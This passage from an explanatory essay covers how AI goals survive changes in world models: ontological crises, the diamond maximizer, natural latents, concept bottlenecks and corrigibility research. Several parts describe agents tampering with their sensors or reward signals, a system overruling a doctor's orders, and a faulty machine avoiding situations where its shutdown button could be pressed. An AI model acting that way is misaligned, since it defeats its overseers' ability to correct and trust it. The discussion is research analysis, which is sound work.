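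Outcomes also need care, because some come from records that use their own concept scheme. The number of recorded heart attacks in the American insurance data more than doubled when officials changed what counted as one, so a model tested against those records could have seemed to fail without any change in its patients. Deaths and laboratory measurements are usually safer, but they also depend on chance. Two patients with the same disease and treatment may fare differently, and that alone does not mean they have two different diseases. The case for splitting a concept is much stronger if doctors find something that predicts which patients will do badly, and if it still does so in patients they had not yet examined.

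## What becomes of a goal written in concepts that turn out wrong?

A doctor who learns that "diabetes" covers two diseases still wants her patients to get well. A machine may have only the faulty concept to go by. If its designers gave it the goal of reducing the number of patients with "diabetes", and it later comes to represent two separate diseases instead, its goal refers to something that its model of the world no longer contains.

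An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal is written in concepts that turn out wrong. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) illustrates this with an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are neither basic nor sharply defined. It may predict the world better but be unable to tell whether one state of the world is better than another.

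### A map from new states to old ones

A utility function, *U*, gives each state of a world model a number, and higher numbers are better. Call the old world model *O*₀ and the new one *O*₁. The designers defined *U* on the states of *O*₀, but the agent now believes *O*₁. De Blanc proposes a translation map, φ, that takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one. The agent can then value a new state *x* at *U*(φ(*x*)). The map may be probabilistic and spread one new state over several old ones, in which case the value is an average:

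U′(*x*) = Σₛ φ(*s* | *x*) · *U*(*s*)

To choose φ, he assumes that both models have a finite list of states, which the agent cannot observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a signal that depends on the new state. A matrix *T*ᵃ gives the probabilities of moving between states after action *a*, and a matrix *A* gives the probability of each signal in each state. Both models have the same actions and signals.

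The method also looks for a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse. With a good pair of maps, each model can simulate the other. The agent could translate its present state into the old model, work out there what an action would do, and translate the result back. It should get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The method therefore picks the pair that makes this total as small as possible:

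Σₐ [ D(*T*₁ᵃ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ᵃφ) + D(*T*₀ᵃ ‖ φ*T*₁ᵃφ⁻¹) ] + D(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + D(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The terms with *T* compare what the models predict about actions, and the terms with *A* compare what they predict about signals. (The paper's printed formula has an extra factor in the last two terms that does not fit the sizes of the matrices, so this version follows its explanation in words.)

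### Five positions instead of four

De Blanc tried the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal assigns a value of 1 to standing at the right end and 0 to standing anywhere else. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions.

A simple search, which started from random maps and kept making small improvements, found several different solutions. The best of ten runs gave this map:

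| New position | Old position | Translated value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. Position 4 is a weaker candidate. It is as far from the left end as the old goal was, but an agent there sees neither end, whereas under the old model it should see the right end when it reaches its goal.

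De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two ends but less so of the middle. An agent that starts at position 3 has only a 28 percent chance of returning there after translation to the old model and back. Some loss is unavoidable because a model with four states cannot fully distinguish five positions. The loss does no harm here because the goal concerns an end.

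De Blanc meant the paper to open the subject, and called the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and is too slow for large ones. It does not cover continuous models, models with time steps of different lengths, or an agent whose sensors or motors change. In the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader called the search for a specific algorithm "doomed or at least highly premature" because choosing a world model involves so many philosophical problems. Another asked why the paper uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. This asymmetry matters less here because the formula compares the models in both directions, so swapping them leaves the total unchanged.

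### Splits, merges and jumps

Splitting a concept causes a lot of trouble for old records, because updating them means translating old concepts into new ones. A goal needs the opposite translation, from new states to old ones, so merges are harder than splits. If microbiologists divide an organism into species A and B, a goal of preventing infections with that organism still applies, because infections with either species map to the old concept and inherit its value. But if one new state replaces two old states that had different values, the map has to divide the new state between them, which gives it a compromise value that nobody chose.

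But when a model splits one concept into two, mapping both back to the old term can preserve a mistake. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory system that was meant to reduce neurotransmitter secretion comes to represent serotonin from nerve cells and serotonin from mast cells separately. If both are mapped to the old term "serotonin secretion", a drug that affects only mast cells still counts as a success, even though it doesn't reduce neurotransmitter secretion. The method can carry over a goal whose concepts were merely too coarse, but it can't detect that one concept was wrongly related to another.

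Another objection is that the value the translated goal assigns may jump at the boundaries between old states. Suppose an agent has to travel as far east as it can along a road. Its old model divides the road into ten sections, worth 0 to 9 points from west to east, and its new model has a hundred positions. If each new position maps to one section with certainty, the agent gains a point only when it enters the next section. With little fuel left, it might stop just past a boundary even though it could have gone further.

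A probabilistic map can soften the jumps by giving positions near a boundary some probability of belonging to either section. In the corridor, if the four old positions had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would be worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. But maps are selected for how well they simulate, and a smooth value is at most a by-product. A jump is also not always a fault. If the road crosses a border and the purpose of the journey is to leave the country, reaching the last metre before the border is worth nothing unless the traveller crosses it, and a list of ten numbers does not record whether that was its author's purpose.

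The average can also wrongly suggest that the agent is uncertain. An agent at position 3 knows exactly where it is, and the even split arises because the old model has no single counterpart for that position. Under Field's rule for words with two possible referents, a question stays unsettled when the two readings give different answers. The translated utility function instead settles such a question by assigning partial credit.

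### Goals about the agent's own inputs

An agent avoids the crisis if its goal refers only to its sensory inputs, since these stay the same whatever it comes to believe about their causes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, has such a goal. It acts to maximise the numbers that arrive on a reward channel.

De Blanc rejects this solution because people build an agent for its effects on the world. A reward signal only stands in for those effects, and manipulating the signal may be easier for the agent than producing the effects. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of an agent whose goal is to see pictures of diamonds. The agent could build a device that takes over its camera and shows it those pictures, without making any diamonds.

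A commenter on the Arbital page defends a different use of perception. An agent that has learned from experience what a "programmer" is could use the same learning process to find programmers again after its model of physics changes. The commenter thinks nobody should write goals by hand in the terms of a fixed world model, and that toy problems tempt people to do it because their goals look easy to write down. This is a good answer for systems that learn their goals from examples. But such a system still has to extend what it learned to cases unlike the examples, and two extensions may fit all the examples equally well, as two extensions of "jade" did when jadeite reached China.

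### Making diamonds

The most discussed of these toy problems is *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015), which asks how to program an agent with unlimited computing power to make as much diamond as possible. Yudkowsky chose diamond because it has a crisp definition, so nobody can blame the difficulty on the complexity of human values. A carbon atom, defined as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, counts as diamond while it shares electrons with exactly four other carbon atoms. The agent's score is the total time that carbon atoms spend in that state. A reader's comment quotes an earlier version that said "three", which is the number of other carbon atoms each one bonds to in graphite, and asks whether it should be four.

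Arbital distinguishes two reasons a definition of diamond that looks correct might fail. The designers may not know what the world is made of, or they may know that but be unable to find where the agent's model represents diamonds.

In a hypothetical example, programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei build the agent in 1900. In its world model, a carbon atom is a basic object of type 6, with a list of the atoms it bonds to. The goal is to maximise the number of type-6 objects bound to exactly four other type-6 objects, but experiments then reveal that atoms have nuclei.

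If the agent can adopt nuclear physics, it faces an ontological crisis, because the new model has no basic objects of type 6 (carbon). The common-sense response is to redefine carbon as a nucleus with six protons and keep pursuing the goal. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says nobody has a formula for it. De Blanc's method is a candidate for very small models, but no agent could run it on a model of the universe.

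If the agent can only consider universes made of basic atoms, it never reaches that crisis, but it may behave more strangely. The simplest explanation it can consider is that a gigantic computer, itself made of basic atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to its camera. Diamonds in the simulation do not count toward its goal, so the agent would try to increase the amount of diamond in the outer universe where it supposes the computer to be. Arbital says it is not obvious what the agent would do then. An agent that accepted nuclear physics but gave every nuclear universe the same value would behave the same way.

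The other problem, finding diamonds in the model, can arise without new physics. An agent that learns its own world model may store "diamond" as a pattern of numbers that no human chose. It may also switch to a more efficient representation at any time, so Arbital expects designers to meet this problem long before an agent revises the laws of nature. One suggestion is to search the model for anything that fits a description, such as objects that have six smaller parts of one kind and bond to four similar objects. Another is to look for whatever causes pictures that people have labelled "diamond".

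Either search can find the wrong thing. Atoms in a silicon crystal also bond to four similar atoms, so a description that left out the six protons would match silicon too. Pictures of diamonds have common causes besides the diamonds, including the camera. Guide Labs' language model Steerling avoids the search by giving each named concept a fixed place from the start, though leakage can still make the name misleading.

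### Does "diamond" need an exact boundary?

Nuclear physics also raises the question of whether a diamond can be made of carbon-14, which the programmers of 1900 could not have considered. Carbon-14 atoms have eight neutrons, where most carbon atoms have six, but they form the same chemical bonds. Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, so it includes carbon-14. But carbon-14 is radioactive, and half of any quantity turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, so someone who wanted diamonds to last might leave it out.

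Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People can agree on a detailed scientific description of a chimpanzee's brain and abilities and still disagree about how much a chimpanzee matters. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities answers that question, perhaps without noticing. A new definition of "carbon" could likewise settle whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

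Alignment researchers disagree about whether an automatic method could extend a concept like "diamond" on its own. A sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a method learns from cases that people can judge, and can correctly answer at least one further case without ever wrongly answering "yes".
2. Its new answers can join the examples, and the method can run again.
3. If it always gets further, it will eventually answer every case, including those where people would have to decide what they care about.
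4. The original examples contained no such decisions, so it is a mystery where the method got them.

Critics reply that the argument assumes there is a complete and true boundary to find. If a machine takes a diamond apart atom by atom and rebuilds it, there may be no fact about whether the owner still has the same diamond. The method could return "unclear" for such cases. An agent that must keep a diamond safe could still choose plans in which the diamond clearly stays in one piece.

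The sceptics answer that a method also needs some information about human values to determine where to stop. A diamond replaced molecule by molecule with its mirror image is as good as the original, but mirror-image glucose tastes sweet and gives the body no energy. A method that treated reflection as harmless because it is harmless for gems would be wrong about food, and the difference could not be found from the geometry.

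The critics seem right that an agent can make or guard diamonds without a complete boundary, since many cases are clear. But the mirror example shows that a method may treat an unclear case as clear. It does not show that every method must fail, because somebody could add examples about food, but they would first have to realise that those examples were missing. Curators of the Gene Ontology had the same difficulty before they added bacteria.

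### Rescuing a goal

People go through something similar when science changes their picture of the world. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends that if something people value turns out to be made of other things, they should by default value those things in the same way. The page imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Under this rule, warmth still exists in the moving particles and a warm summer is still better than a cold winter, so they need not despair that the universe contains no basic warmth.

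Arbital presents the rule as a judgement about what people ought to do. Logic alone does not require it, because someone who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as someone who went on caring. The argument for the rule is that it would be odd to end up valuing nothing just because the world has parts, and this can only appeal to people who have not yet made up their minds.

The rule is harder to apply when the old concept grouped different things together. Suppose these people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers along with the heat of a fire. By default, the old value would carry over to both, and de Blanc's map would give the same result. But after learning how different the two are, people might reasonably change their minds about the peppers.

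A concept that refers to nothing needs different treatment. Some scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. If someone had decided that this fluid was what made warmth good, the real thing most like it might be electricity. It would be absurd for them to value electricity instead. Arbital suggests going back to the feelings about warmth that came before the theory and attaching those to the moving particles that actually make things warm. It does not settle how far back to go. Belief in equal rights, for example, owes something to the belief that God created all souls equal, and many people who have given up the religious belief would not want to lose the moral one.

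A program with a hand-written utility function has no earlier feelings to return to. A rule that counts type-6 objects doesn't include the reason anyone wanted diamonds. Designers would have to supply the reason separately, such as by recording the goal's purpose. Similarly, the temple priest could have interpreted the order for jade more easily if the founder had explained the reason for it.

There also has to be some limit on what counts as a reasonable translation. *Science informed normativity*, a 2022 post on carrying values from one world model to another, points out that without one, someone could pretend to have the old model and act on the old values. De Blanc's formula comes close to this, because the agent uses the new model to predict what will happen but judges the outcome as if the old model were true.

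### Concepts that a new model cannot lose

Designers could try to write a goal in concepts that will carry over to a new model, instead of repairing the goal after its concepts turn out wrong. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out which concepts are guaranteed to translate, under some assumptions about the new model.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each agent explains those observations with latent variables, which are quantities in its model that it does not observe directly. Their latent variables may be completely different. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

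- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, neither part of the world gives any further information about the other, so P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) · P(*X*₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: either part is enough to work out Λ, so H(Λ | *X*₁) = 0 and H(Λ | *X*₂) = 0.

Suppose two strangers each write a letter on the same day, and the letters have nothing in common except the date at the top. The date is then a natural latent variable, because anyone can read it from either letter, and someone who already knows it learns nothing about one letter by reading the other.

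The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latent variables both satisfy mediation. Alice can then be certain that hers is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. Redundancy is sufficient because it means Alice's variable can be worked out from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone, so it is part of the information they share. All of that information has to pass through Bob's variable, so his must contain hers. For instance, Bob might represent the weather as well as the date, but he cannot explain why the letters agree without representing the date.

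For the other direction, Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent variable, since anyone who already knows *X*₁ has nothing left to learn about it from *X*₂. He could also use *X*₂. If Alice's variable has to be a function of whatever Bob chooses, it must be a function of *X*₁ alone and also of *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Exact cases are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell prove a version that allows for errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is almost fair, the two batches will nearly always have the same majority. On average, someone who has seen one batch is uncertain about the other batch's majority by only 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias is uncertain about the majority by at most about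 0.12 bits on average.

To apply this to an ontological crisis, let Alice be the agent before the discovery and Bob the same agent afterwards. Wentworth and Lorell's main example of a natural latent variable is temperature. In a settled gas, any sizeable portion gives almost the same temperature reading, and once the temperature is known, the detailed states of two distant portions are nearly independent. De Blanc's agent could keep its goal after adopting quantum physics. If its new model accounts for everything that distant portions of the gas have in common, it contains enough information to work out the temperature, even if it doesn't include atoms.

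The guarantee holds only if the old and new models agree about the chosen observations. Scientists usually adopt a new theory because it makes some different predictions, but the two theories need to agree only about the parts of the world that define the concept. A designer who wants a goal to last should therefore write it in terms of things the old theory already predicts well.

The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, not how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that working out which words name natural latent variables is hard. So their result helps more when we don't know what diamonds are made of than when we don't know where the agent's model represents them.

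### Do human concepts qualify?

Some data have no natural latent variable, even approximately. Wentworth and Lorell are still optimistic that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. They point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people recognise, and that engineers can merge separately trained networks. This evidence makes it reasonable to expect some convergence, but it doesn't measure mediation or redundancy for any particular human concept.

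Whether a concept qualifies as a natural latent variable depends partly on how much each observation reveals about it. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and two tests for it are each right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. The disease explains why the tests tend to agree, so it satisfies mediation. But it is far from satisfying redundancy, because one test result still leaves 0.47 bits of the original one bit of uncertainty. If each observation were a batch of 25 such tests, either batch alone would almost always show whether the patient has the disease, and the disease would be very close to a natural latent variable.

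The bacteria are a harder test. If the two observations are two halves of a bacterium's main chromosome, the old genus *Clostridium* fails the mediation condition, because it lumped many genera together. Even if you know that a bacterium belongs to the old group, you can infer from one half of its chromosome which newer genus it belongs to, and so a good deal about the other half. The narrower genera should do better, so here the condition favours the classification that biologists eventually adopted.

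"Able to cause anthrax" fails for another reason. The concept is not redundant, because neither half of the chromosome shows whether the bacterium also carries the plasmids with the toxin genes. Yet it is the concept a public health laboratory needs. Plasmid DNA would reveal the danger, and a new model might well represent it, but the chromosome data do not guarantee that it will. A concept can be central to a goal even if a good model of the same observations does not have to contain it.

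The concept of diamond is a better candidate for translation. Either half of a stone is enough to show that it is diamond, and this redundancy is the condition that matters for translation into a model like Bob's. "Diamond", as people could test for it in 1900, should therefore carry over to nuclear physics. The theorem does not establish whether those people would have wanted diamonds made of carbon-14.

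### Condensation

A natural latent variable captures what all the chosen observations share, but most human concepts apply to some things and not others. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation deals with whole systems of concepts. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. A good set of notebooks keeps the total amount of text fetched as small as possible. If two subjects both use differential equations, putting the equations in their own notebook keeps the clerk from fetching the same material twice for a visitor who asks about both.

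Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives a small worked example. A coin toss chooses a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two words on that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The topic carries one bit of information, and so does each choice of word. To reconstruct the first two words, a reader needs three bits:

| How the information is stored | Bits fetched for words 1 and 2 |
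|---|---|
| each word separately, with its topic | 4 |
| the topic once, tagged for all three words | 3 |
| the topic with word 1, and again in a note tagged for words 2 and 3 | 4 |

Eisenstat proved that any two systems that score close enough to the ideal must contain approximately the same concepts. More exactly, they must agree about the information that applies to a given set of questions or to any larger set containing it, although they may divide that information differently. If an agent's old and new world models both organised the same answers this well, the agent could translate a goal from one to the other.

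The ideal often cannot be achieved. Demski notes that some data cannot be organised this way even approximately, and that the theory covers the cost of fetching information but not of computing with it. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, says that the theory still needs less artificial examples, and describes cases where concepts do not match one to one. For example, two people might summarise the path of a random walk by recording its position at different moments. Each position in one summary is then roughly determined by a few positions in the other, but not by any single one. A goal could survive such a change, but no single new concept would replace the one it used.

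Kirchner tried the score on small language models. One method for extracting concepts, a sparse autoencoder, describes a network's internal state with many features, only a few of which are active at a time. On artificial data with seven known concepts, it got 86 percent of the way to the best possible score. It also did better than the alternatives on the openings of children's stories. But on random passages from the web, no method beat storing each word separately by more than about 0.1 bits. Kirchner attributes this to the choice of questions, which were about words identified by their position in a passage. When a passage starts at a random point, the fourth word has no special connection with the seventh.

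These trials tested the score, not Eisenstat's theorem. Kirchner suggests training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they find the same concepts.

Even if they did, the agreement would hold only for the questions the researchers had chosen. For example, two hospital wards that never prescribed insulin could agree perfectly on a single concept of "diabetes".

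## How should a system act while its concepts are in doubt?

Doctors often have to choose a treatment before anyone has settled whether a disease concept is sound. Suppose a hospital system recommends treatment for a disease that doctors have begun to suspect is really two. In fact, 80 percent of the patients have condition A and 20 percent have condition B. A drug is worth +10 to a patient with A, whom it cures, and −30 to a patient with B, whose kidneys it damages. Leaving a patient untreated is worth 0, and an accurate test for the two conditions costs 1. The system could follow any of five policies:

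- *Keep the old concept and record its version.* The system goes on treating the disease as one.
- *Abstain and flag the case.* It makes no recommendation and passes the patient to a doctor.
- *Act only where the candidates agree.* It recommends only what is right for both A and B.
- *Weigh the candidates and ask.* It works out the average result of each option, and orders the test if the answer is worth more than it costs.
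- *Revise the concept and proceed.* It divides the patients into two groups by its own criteria and treats one of them.

| Policy | Who gets the drug | Average value per patient |
|---|---|---|
| keep the old concept | everyone | +2 |
| abstain and flag | nobody, until a doctor decides | 0 |
| act on agreement | nobody | 0 |
| weigh and ask | patients who test positive for A | +7 |
| revise and proceed | patients the system assigns to A | −6 to +8 |

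Treating everyone gives an average benefit of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = +2, but one patient in five suffers serious harm. Recording the concept's version doesn't help those patients at the time, but it lets the hospital find them once editors have split the concept and linked it to its successors.

Abstaining and acting on agreement both score 0 here, but they differ when some treatment helps everyone. If extra fluids are worth +3 in both conditions, a system that acts on agreement will recommend them, but one that abstains won't. Acting on agreement applies Field's rule of truth on all readings to actions. The score of 0 also depends on waiting being harmless. If every untreated patient lost 15 points, A and B would still call for different decisions about the drug, and withholding it would be 17 points worse on average than treating everyone.

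Revising the concept has the widest range of results. A system that sorts every patient correctly gains 8 points without needing a test. If it divides them by something irrelevant, such as age, and treats half, it gains 1 point, which is worse than not dividing them. If it mixes up the two groups, treating those it should leave untreated and vice versa, it loses 6.

### When is it worth asking?

The test raises the average from +2 to +7, so it would be worth buying at any price below 6. More generally, let *q* be the share of patients with condition B. Without a test, the best choice is to treat everyone if *q* is below 25 percent and nobody if it is above. A perfect test then gains

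30*q* if *q* < 0.25, and 10(1 − *q*) if *q* > 0.25

because it either spares the patients with B or finds the patients with A. At a cost of 1, testing pays whenever *q* is between about 3 and 90 percent. The test doesn't have to be perfect either. One that is right 90 percent of the time in both conditions would still give an average of +5.6.

All this assumes that the system already has A and B as candidates. A system with only the old concept can learn from past patients that the drug is worth +2 on average, but it will calculate that the test is worth nothing, because it cannot represent which kind of disease a patient has. Whatever the result, the patient still has "the disease", for which the drug is worth +2, and running the test would only reduce that to +1.

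Even a slight doubt can justify a trial. Suppose the system thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the disease is two conditions, and expects 1,000 more patients. It could test and treat the next 20 and compare their results, which would lose 20 points. If there are two conditions, at least one of the 20 will almost certainly have B, and its effect should be easy to notice. The system could then gain 5 points on each of the other 980 patients by testing them, or 4,900 points in total. One percent of that is 49 points, which is more than the 20 lost, so the trial is worthwhile. If the system gives the two-condition idea a probability of zero, no number of future patients will justify the trial.

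### Models that abstain or defer

Researchers have added several forms of abstention to concept bottleneck models. The model in *Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (2022) predicts the answer directly when it is unsure of its concepts, and the one in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (2024) gives no answer when its confidence is too low. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes a model that compares an image's concept scores with a typical profile for each class and lists every class whose profile is close enough. The method guarantees that, on average, the list contains the right class at a chosen rate. A user could then act only if every class on the list calls for the same action.

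These methods respond to doubt about which concepts apply to a case. They work less well, or not at all, when the concepts themselves are wrong. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for diagnosing medical images that looks up concepts one at a time and abstains on uncertain ones. A model may reach the right diagnosis from wrong findings, and the method is meant to reduce this. On five sets of images, 27.1 percent of the correct diagnoses by the best earlier method relied on at least one wrongly predicted concept. The new method reduced this to 9.6 percent and used fewer than half as many concepts.

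But the method assumes that its concepts are complete for the diagnosis. It chooses the concept that best separates cases with different diagnoses, and uses the remaining uncertainty to decide when to stop:

G = 1 − Σ *p*(*y*)²

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability of diagnosis *y*. If two diagnoses are equally likely, G is 0.5. In the drug example, every patient has the same diagnosis under the old concept, so G starts at 0. The method would stop before looking up anything, even a finding that distinguishes A from B.

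Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, distinguish two reasons for doubt about a text. The model may not have learned enough, or the text may be ambiguous, like a restaurant review that calls the waiter "efficient, I suppose". Their model has five predictors for each concept, and disagreement among them indicates that it has more to learn. A separate part learns to predict when human annotators will disagree. The two measures determine what happens to each case:

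| | Predictors agree | Predictors disagree |
|---|---|---|
| text seems clear | answer automatically | collect more data |
| text seems ambiguous | send to a person | abstain |

On restaurant reviews, one version's measure of ambiguity correlated at 0.742 with how often annotators marked a concept as unknown, compared with 0.298 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. Disagreement among the predictors correlated less strongly with the model's mistakes, at 0.251. The ambiguity measure might help editors find a concept that people understand differently. But all five predictors use the same list of concepts. If doctors agree that a patient has "the disease" and the predictors agree too, the case falls in the top left of the table, and the system prescribes the drug automatically.

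A model can also learn when a person is likely to do better. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, let a model hand over any single concept, the final answer, or both. During training, a wrong answer costs 1 whoever gives it, and each question to a person costs an extra λ. They tested the model on images of ten kinds of object with 16 concepts, which could not distinguish a deer from a cat:

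| Model | Accuracy when asking is free |
|---|---|
| may defer on concepts only | 90.7% |
| may defer on the final answer only | 91.9% |
| may defer on both | 98.4% |

Correcting the concepts is not enough to tell a deer from a cat, so the person must also be able to give the final answer. The improvement also depended on the penalty for asking, λ. With λ at 0.5, the model rarely asked, and its accuracy fell to 82.9 percent. On bird photographs, where the simulated people sometimes misjudged the concepts, deferring to them on concepts did not help.

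This model could learn to defer on deer and cats because they had different labels in its training data. It would not learn to refer patients with A or B to a doctor from hospital records that give both the same label.

A system can also abstain indiscriminately. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests whether language models decline to answer questions about concepts that do not exist. Many models did so selectively, but the three that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. In the hospital, a system that flagged every patient would catch everyone with B, but would leave the doctors with all the work.

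### Obeying someone who has the missing concept

A doctor who already distinguishes A from B could tell the system whom to treat. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study whether a machine should always follow such orders. In their model, a person orders an action at each step and a robot decides whether to carry it out. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features:

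R(*s*, *a*) = θ · φ(*s*, *a*)

Here φ lists the features of action *a* in situation *s*, and θ gives the weight of each. Like the robot arm that people corrected by pushing it, this robot has to infer the weights from a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

If the robot's model is correct, acting on its best estimate of the weights gives results at least as good, on average, as always obeying. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the results are better on average. To do better than the person's orders, the robot has to disobey sometimes.

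The result changes if the robot's list of features is wrong. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, robots that lacked some of the features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than robots with the correct list, and still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

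The hospital system lacks the feature that separates A from B. Suppose the doctor orders the drug for 80 patients and withholds it from 20 others who look the same to the system. The system's best explanation is that the drug is good and the doctor makes a mistake one time in five. It would therefore overrule the doctor and treat all 100, which lowers the average from +8 to +2.

Milli and colleagues propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period and tests whether the weights it would estimate from each order alone would lead it to choose the ordered action. A robot that uses the best-fitting weights should nearly always pass. If it often fails, it probably lacks a feature, so it should continue to obey. In the simulations, a trial period of ten orders helped robots that lacked features and did not hurt the others in the long run.

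However, the check would not save the patients with B, because each order passes when the system considers it alone. An order to give the drug makes sense if the drug is good, and an order to withhold it makes sense if the drug is bad. The problem appears only when the system compares orders for patients it cannot tell apart.

Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that errors in a machine's model can leave it with no reason to defer. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine learns what a person wants by interacting with them. In Carey's example, the machine can choose a safe action worth 1 or a gamble worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. There is also a 10 percent chance that a sign error by the programmers makes the machine believe the gamble is worth 2 + 52θ.

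The error makes the gamble look better than the safe action whether θ is 0 or 1, so nothing the person says about θ can change the machine's choice. In the 5 percent of cases where the machine has the error and θ is 1, the person loses 50 points. These losses lower the average by 2.5 points, and no case can gain more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the person gives.

Adding a shutdown button makes no difference if the machine decides whether to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the person can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it gambles anyway, which brings the average to 0.9. But a faulty machine may find a way to avoid the situations in which the person can press the button. A large reward for shutting down would make even a working machine switch itself off. Carey also considers a reward equal to the machine's expected loss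 from shutting down, but then even a tiny benefit from avoiding the button would make the machine avoid it.

In another of Carey's examples, the machine's concepts are at fault. It represents a good action and a bad action as one, and always performs the bad one when it chooses that combined action. Whenever the person orders the good action, the machine records an order for the combined action, exactly as it predicted. It therefore passes Milli and colleagues' check and performs the bad action from then on. In the hospital, the system might use one concept, "treat", for both "give the drug" and "test, then give the drug if the patient has A". If the doctor always ordered the test, the system would conclude that its model of the doctor was accurate. It would then give everyone the drug without testing them.

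Carey's games show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are, because the probabilities and losses are invented. The games also do not refute Milli and colleagues, who likewise warn that a wrong model can make a robot disobey when it shouldn't, but Carey disagrees with them about the remedy. A longer list of features helps only if it includes the one that matters, and Carey argues that no machine could reason about everything that might matter. Carey would rather have a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system is wrong, and thinks it is feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) draws only a narrow lesson from Carey's paper, that a machine may still resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty about the reward inappropriately.

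Even a complete list of candidate goals may not be enough to identify a person's real goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers an observer who sees one action and must choose between two goals. Suppose the action is the single best one for the person's real goal, but is one of two tied for best for the other goal. If the goals seemed equally likely beforehand, the observer can be at most two-thirds sure of the real one, even if the person never makes mistakes. Similarly, seeing a doctor give the drug to a patient with A does not show whether she would also have given it to a patient with B.

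### Should a system extend its own concepts?

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong introduced the term "model splintering" for the problems that arise when a system moves from one imperfect model of the world to another. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short introduction to the idea co-written by Armstrong, uses the definition of death as an example. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and nearly always meant that the brain was dying too. Surgeons can now stop a patient's heart during a transplant, and the patient may be walking the next day. A police robot with the old definition would arrest the surgeons for killing their patients.

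Their remedy is concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to new conditions in a way that keeps as much of its meaning as possible. They argue that AI systems will need this ability:

1. Outside mathematics, every concept stands for a collection of features that usually occur together.
2. New technology or other changes can separate those features.
3. The examples a system learned from do not show which feature matters once they separate.
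4. A system that will act in new conditions must therefore be able to extend its concepts.

They also point out that people do this all the time. Parliaments clarify legal terms when new situations arise, and dictionaries revise their definitions.

It follows from the argument that somebody has to extend the concepts, but not that the system should do it alone. The phrase "as much of its meaning as possible" leaves open which parts of the meaning count most. Once a heart could keep beating after brain activity had stopped, doctors and lawmakers had to decide what "death" would mean for organ donation and inheritance, much as Chinese speakers had to decide whether jadeite was jade. A system with a goal also has a reason to prefer some definitions to others. Franklin and colleagues themselves describe a system that has to lower carbon dioxide levels but interferes with the sensors instead.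 If such a system could revise the concept "carbon dioxide level", it might define it as "whatever the sensors report".

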